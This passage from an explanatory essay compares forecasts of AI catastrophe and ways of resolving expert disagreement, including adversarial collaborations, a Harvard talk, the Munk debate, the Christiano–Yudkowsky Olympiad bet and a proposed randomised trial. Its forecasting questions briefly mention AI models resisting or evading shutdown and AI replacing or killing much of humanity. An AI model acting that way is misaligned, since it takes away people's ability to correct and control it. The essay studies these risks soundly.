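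| Median chance of at least one such outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

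The two groups agreed less closely than the figures of 40% and 30% suggest. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding all these outcomes, and at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave a lower figure. The groups may also have had different outcomes in mind, since both extinction and a miserable population count. Nobody alive today will be able to check the forecasts, which are for the year 3023.

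The survey is more useful for locating the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

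Sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to control resources. Societies might also decide not to use the AI they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% among the concerned.

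The strict definition of catastrophe also accounts for some of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, a ratio of 32. For existential catastrophe, the ratio at the end of the project was about 170. Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be far harder than killing most people. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), said his views were close to the concerned group's, except that he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, so the focus on extinction might be misleading. He also asked whether AI would count as having replaced humans as the main force if people chose to follow AI advisers that served their interests.

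### Different starting points

The groups also differed in their broader assumptions about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, a species hundreds of thousands of years old, would die out this century, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer.

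The two groups also multiplied the probabilities of different things. Sceptics tended to list the steps that would have to go wrong. If extinction needs five steps, each with a 25% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Concerned participants tended to list what would have to go right. If survival needs five successes, each with a 95% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of disaster. The probabilities for each step are invented and seem moderate, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians. Either method can mislead someone who leaves out other routes to the same result, or who treats the steps as independent when one makes the next more likely.

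The two groups also gave theory different weight. Both thought there was a 5% chance that, by 2030, experts chosen by the concerned side would accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. That would lower the concerned group's median forecast to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems and doubted that long chains of reasoning could predict it.

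The two groups disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and people within the groups disagreed about what such growth would mean for AI risk. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk and four of neither. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to cause it would be dangerous, and others that such AI would have to be under control. Agreeing about growth would therefore not necessarily resolve a disagreement about risk.

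Rosenberg and colleagues don't know where these habits of thought come from. They noticed that sceptics met deadlines more reliably and answered emails more fully, and wondered whether personality differences played a part. Professional training could also explain these habits, since superforecasters earned their title on questions where past frequencies are a good guide.

### Can people predict their own updates?

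Both measures of a crux assume that people know how they would react to an event that hasn't happened, and the project gives reasons to doubt this. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% for the chance of an existential catastrophe if these disasters occurred. When the institute asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting median. Individual answers ran from 6% to 90%.

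Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but three later lowered theirs in response to two months of political attention. People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects AI to be harmless might read "resists being shut down" as a technicality, while someone who expects the worst might picture a system defying a government.

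The rankings of the cruxes are uncertain too, because each group had only 11 people. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their participants to test how stable the rankings were. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in roughly three-quarters of the samples, but most of the lower rankings were close to noise. The participants' conditional forecasts and the code are public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, so others can test different measures on them.

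Most of the cruxes will resolve in 2030, but one appears to have resolved already. This was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. It seems to have happened in November 2026 with the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which also settled a forecast by the institute's later expert panel. That favours the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1, though both groups thought the event unlikely. For the median concerned participant, learning the answer was worth only 0.29% as much as learning whether the catastrophe would happen, and for the median sceptic it was worth nothing. By their own estimates, then, the result should hardly change what either believes about catastrophe.

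## Other formats and what they changed

Besides the Forecasting Research Institute's two projects, other attempts to bring opponents together range from joint experiments that take years to a public event of about an hour. Most of them also lacked a control group, and some didn't measure beliefs at all.

### Scientists who test their theories together

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark contacted 87 scholars who had worked on 18 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. Twenty-nine scholars from 13 of the projects replied. They were asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory held under different conditions.

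These figures probably make the method look more effective than it is, because every reply came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. The researchers also wrote to the members of one project that had collapsed, but none replied. The 34% is ten people, and the share would fall to 11% if none of the 58 who didn't reply would have described a change. The question also covered both sides, so someone could report a change that only the opponent had made. Those who reported changes said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent, and five people complained that the opponent had changed too little.

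Isch, Tetlock and Clark didn't measure beliefs before and after the projects, so they had to rely on these recollections. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The evidence that the projects produced better research is stronger, though it comes from the same 29 people. Most thought the joint work was better than their other work, and 27 would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances.

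Through joint work, one team discovered that its results drastically contradicted an existing model partly because of one of its own decisions about how to analyse the data. The team said it had definitely changed its mind. Adversarial collaboration suits disputes like this because the opponents can run the analysis both ways and compare the results, but the two sides in the AI dispute seldom have conflicting measurements of the same thing.

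A much larger project tested two theories of how the brain produces experience, but did not settle the dispute between them (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and is located mainly towards the back of the brain. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would count as failures. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

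Integrated information theory and global workspace theory each failed a test that their own supporters had accepted. Integrated information theory passed one test, since activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image did. But it also predicted that areas there would stay synchronised throughout, and they didn't. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was missing.

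Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, and the two sides wrote separate interpretations. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) notes that supporters of global workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data. The project made the disagreement clearer, but it didn't track how confident the theorists were, so it can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged that a theorist could revise the claim about brain regions and keep the mathematical core. People on either side of the AI risk debate can do something similar. If models still can't evade shutdown in 2030, a worried researcher can keep the argument and move the date. If they can, a sceptic can say that people will contain them. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two common defences of failed predictions: that the event almost happened, and that it will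 happen eventually. The second defence may be correct, since an uneventful 2030 doesn't refute a forecast about 2100. Giving a probability for each deadline in advance makes that defence harder to use dishonestly.

### An hour at Harvard

The best measurements of a public event come from a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and they could answer an anonymous survey before and after the event about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed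 both surveys.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the shift, because people chose from seven ranges and the median jumped 20 points when the middle person moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

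How much people changed their views depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Had heard about AI risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
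| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The reversal among self-described experts comes from two people, and chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.25). The trend across all the groups is better supported, and is what one would expect if the arguments were new to some of the audience and familiar to the rest, as in an epistemic bubble. Disputes between experts mostly involve people like those in the bottom two rows.

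Before the event, people who knew more about the subject and people who knew less gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more, so the gap between the groups had widened.

The event had no control group or follow-up, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't impress them. Some who answered both surveys may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour on the dangers of AI. A talk by a sceptic, with Soares's arguments as the counterpoint, might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether newcomers responded to the quality of the arguments or to whichever side got the main slot.

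### A debate with a vote

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners.

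Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But the 3% was a swing, which is the difference between the share of people who switched one way and the share who switched the other. If 13% had moved against the motion and 10% towards it, the swing would also have been three points, though 23% had changed their opinions.

It is also possible that nobody changed their mind. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reported that the voting system failed at the end of the night, so people had to vote by email. If an eighth of the motion's supporters hadn't voted by email and every opponent had, support would have fallen from 67% to 64%. One commenter pointed out that 92% of the audience had said at the start that they could change their minds, and that most apparently hadn't.

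A yes-or-no vote also hides most of what the two sides disagree about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both call AI an existential threat. The debate didn't make the disagreement much clearer to viewers either. The post's author thought Bengio and Tegmark had much stronger arguments. One commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points, and took the author's summary as a sign that LessWrong was an echo chamber. But that commenter had still moved towards Bengio's position, mostly because the commenter already knew and agreed with everything LeCun and Mitchell said.

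### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both worry about AI catastrophe but have long disagreed about how suddenly AI will improve. In late 2021 they looked for a prediction that would separate their views and settled on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, close to the experts' figure in the 2022 tournament, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

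In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote down in advance how much credit each result would earn. If an AI won a gold medal, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit", because he had given that result a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, and log₂(16/8) = 1. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, since log₂(92/84) is about 0.13. Someone who had trusted the two men equally could then give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight in the first case, or give Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight in the second. Christiano called that a natural rule, but thought much smaller changes would also be reasonable because neither man had thought carefully about the question.

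He also said how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. His probability of "transformative" AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. For his 2040 forecasts to be consistent, his probability without a gold medal would have to fall only slightly, to about 23.7%, since 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%.

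The unlikely outcome happened in July 2025. Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. According to a comment on the original post, Christiano confirmed the result when a prediction market on the same question paid out.

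Few exchanges about AI have produced such a clear answer, but it settled little of the original dispute. Christiano had warned that the bet would provide hardly any evidence on whether progress is continuous in areas where companies invest heavily, which was closer to what divided them. They had looked for a question on that subject but hadn't found one. By the time the result came in, one commenter had "lost track" of which views had produced the disagreement. The post and its comments don't state whether Christiano raised his forecasts for 2040 as he had planned, so the bet tested one belief without showing whether related beliefs changed.

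### Opponents who wrote an article together

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay on AI as a "normal technology" the same month. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground between the two views was hard to find, and observed that it is difficult to understand one worldview while committed to another.

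In July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed but, to their surprise, could not. Carlini then drafted a joint article, which all of them revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

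The article lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but wouldn't have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that developers should be open about their safety measures. They also agreed that if someone built and deployed "strong AGI" within ten years, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, the result would not be normal.

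Most of their dispute is about whether that condition will be met. *AI 2027* held that strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. The article made the disagreement much clearer, but it gives no sign that the exchange changed anyone's main forecast.

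The timelines had already moved closer together for other reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031 when *AI 2027* came out in April. By November, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. Anyone who compared only the April and November forecasts might have credited the workshop with the change.

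Opponents can agree on a prediction and still be wrong. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By March 2026 Kestin and Soares could already cite novel contributions by AI to theoretical physics, so the prediction may depend on a strict reading of "independently". If it fails, both sides will have made the same mistake, and discussion between them would not have exposed it.

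### Political attitudes and conspiracy theories

Two lines of research outside the AI dispute have reported clearer changes of mind. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes studied whether forecasting makes people less partisan. They proposed that people who have to turn slogans into probabilities and then see how accurate they were will think more critically about their own side, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018). In their two-year tournament on American domestic events, forecasters reported more moderate political attitudes than non-forecasters and thought the other side was more moderate too, according to a summary by the forecasting company Good Judgment.

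That result doesn't carry over directly to AI experts. The study measured political attitudes, where people at both extremes can move toward the middle. A moderate estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't more likely to be right because it is moderate. If the true risk is 20%, a worried researcher who moves to 5% has become less accurate. The tournament's questions also had answers within the two years, so forecasters repeatedly found out that they were wrong, whereas someone forecasting extinction by 2100 doesn't get that feedback.

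The other research uses AI as the persuader. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, another belief that most experts reject. Each then had a two-round conversation with a language model that used facts to argue against the belief. On a 0–100 scale, average confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs.

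Some of that fall may not be due to the conversation. Boissin and colleagues kept only people who started with at least 50% confidence, and people chosen for high scores tend to score a little lower the second time even without an intervention. All the participants heard counterarguments, so there was no untreated group for measuring this effect. Participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, so the study didn't test whether the fall lasted, though Boissin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a lasting reduction.

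Boissin and colleagues did randomly vary one factor that bears on echo chambers, telling some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The label made no significant difference to how far confidence fell, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than who made them. In the expert group, 21% suspected that they were talking to an AI, but excluding them didn't change the result. However, neither label named a group that the participants had learned to distrust, and a safety researcher might react quite differently to an argument from "an accelerationist".

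The larger obstacle is that the model was arguing for a view that experts accept, to people who mostly hadn't heard the evidence. Experts share no such view on AI catastrophe, and many of those who disagree already know each other's evidence. A chatbot could probably still shift their forecasts, but the direction would depend on whoever wrote its instructions.

### The trial nobody has run

These attempts used different people, questions and measures, so they can't show which format works best for AI experts. The nearest precedent for a proper comparison is an undergraduate thesis, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), which analysed data on 518 members of the public who forecast trends in the climate, the economy and war. Each participant was then randomly assigned to see either five similar or five diverse forecasts with explanations, supposedly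 from teammates, and could revise their own.

People who saw similar views revised their forecasts more often, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Seeing five people agree gives a forecaster a clear direction in which to revise, which is missing when the five disagree. A trial that counted every change of mind as a success would therefore favour the format most like an echo chamber.

A trial for the AI dispute could randomly assign people from each side to four groups, all paid the same hourly rate:

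| Group | What its members do | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Make forecasts on the same dates as everyone else, with no other contact | News and second thoughts |
| Reading | Spend 20 hours on the other side's best arguments, alone | Hearing the arguments |
| Same-side discussion | Spend 20 hours discussing the questions with people who agree with them | Discussion in itself |
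| Opposing pairs | Spend 20 hours with an opponent and a neutral moderator, summarising each other's views and looking for cruxes | Meeting an opponent |

The organisers should draw participants from fixed lists, such as authors at AI conferences, alumni of safety fellowships and registered superforecasters, rather than ask funders or colleagues for names. A version for the ethics community would need FAccT and AIES authors and different questions, such as how people would divide a research budget between present and future harms, or how many people a particular hiring system will wrongly reject. Accelerationists would again be hard to sample because no list of them exists.

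Participants would answer privately before the trial, at the end, and again six and twelve months later. Four outcomes matter:

- *Movement towards the other side*, in both percentage points and log-odds.
- *Accuracy* on questions that resolve within a year, using the squared-error score.
- *Understanding*, tested by whether people on the other side can tell a participant's summary of their case from one that a colleague wrote.
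- *Trust*, tested by how much weight participants give the same argument under an insider's name and under an outsider's.

The results would help distinguish between explanations for lasting disagreement. If people who only read moved as far as people in opposing pairs, and both moved further than the control group, participants would have been missing the arguments, as in an epistemic bubble. If participants understood the other side's case but gave it less weight when it carried an outsider's name, regardless of that person's record, an echo chamber would be more likely. If all four groups moved equally, the news would probably be the cause.

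The trial would have to be large. If the standard deviation of people's changes is one unit of log-odds, which is only a guess, each group would need about 63 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a half-unit difference between two groups at the 5% significance level. Half a unit is a move from 20% to 13%, or from 0.1% to 0.16%. The two sides in the 2023 project each moved by only about a quarter of a unit, and detecting a difference that small would take about 250 people per group, or 1,000 in all. Paying the three active groups $100 an hour would cost $1.5 million.

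Recruitment would probably be harder than raising the money, since half the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament. A first trial could use only the control group and the opposing pairs. The organisers should keep surveying people who quit. They could also repeat the analysis, as Boissin and colleagues did, assuming that anyone they lost hadn't changed at all.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial collaboration in consciousness research in which each theorist registers predictions for every experiment, along with their confidence in them. Separate laboratories analyse the data, and nobody declares a winner until all the experiments are finished. Supporters of each format could also register their predictions and confidence before the trial, so that they couldn't explain away a disappointing result.

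### The formats compared

The table includes the Forecasting Research Institute's two projects for comparison. "Not measured" means nobody reported a later check on the same people's beliefs.

| Format | Participants | Duration | Control group | Change | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' adversarial collaborations | 29 scholars from 13 projects | Varied | None | 34% reported a change, 24% none, 41% "complicated" | Not measured |
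| Consciousness experiments | Supporters of two theories, with 256 volunteers | Several stages | None for the theorists' beliefs | Both theories challenged; beliefs not measured | Not measured |
| 2022 forecasting tournament | 169 superforecasters and experts | Four months | None | Gap on AI extinction narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 points | Not measured |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI | 22 people | Eight weeks | None | Gap narrowed from 24.9 to 19.9 points | Not measured |
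| Harvard event | 89 attendees | About an hour | None | Mean estimate of risk up 6 points; less or none among the knowledgeable | Not measured |
| Munk Debate | Live audience | One evening | None | Support for the motion down 3 points | Not measured |
| Olympiad bet | Christiano and Yudkowsky | Late 2021 to July 2025 | None | One bit of credit to Yudkowsky | Result confirmed; revised forecasts not given |
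| Joint article on AI's future | Authors of two rival accounts | Two-day workshop, then months of drafting | None | 11 agreed points; no shift credited to the exchange | Not measured |
| Political forecasting tournament | Forecasters of American events | Two years | Non-forecasters | Forecasters more moderate | Not reported in the summary |
| Similar or diverse teammates | 518 members of the public | Up to 90 minutes | Random assignment to similar or diverse views | More revisions with similar views; no difference in accuracy | Not measured |
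| AI dialogues | 955 people with beliefs that experts reject | Two rounds of chat | Random labels, but no untreated group | Confidence down 10 points for conspiracy theories, 5 for other beliefs | Lasting in an earlier experiment |
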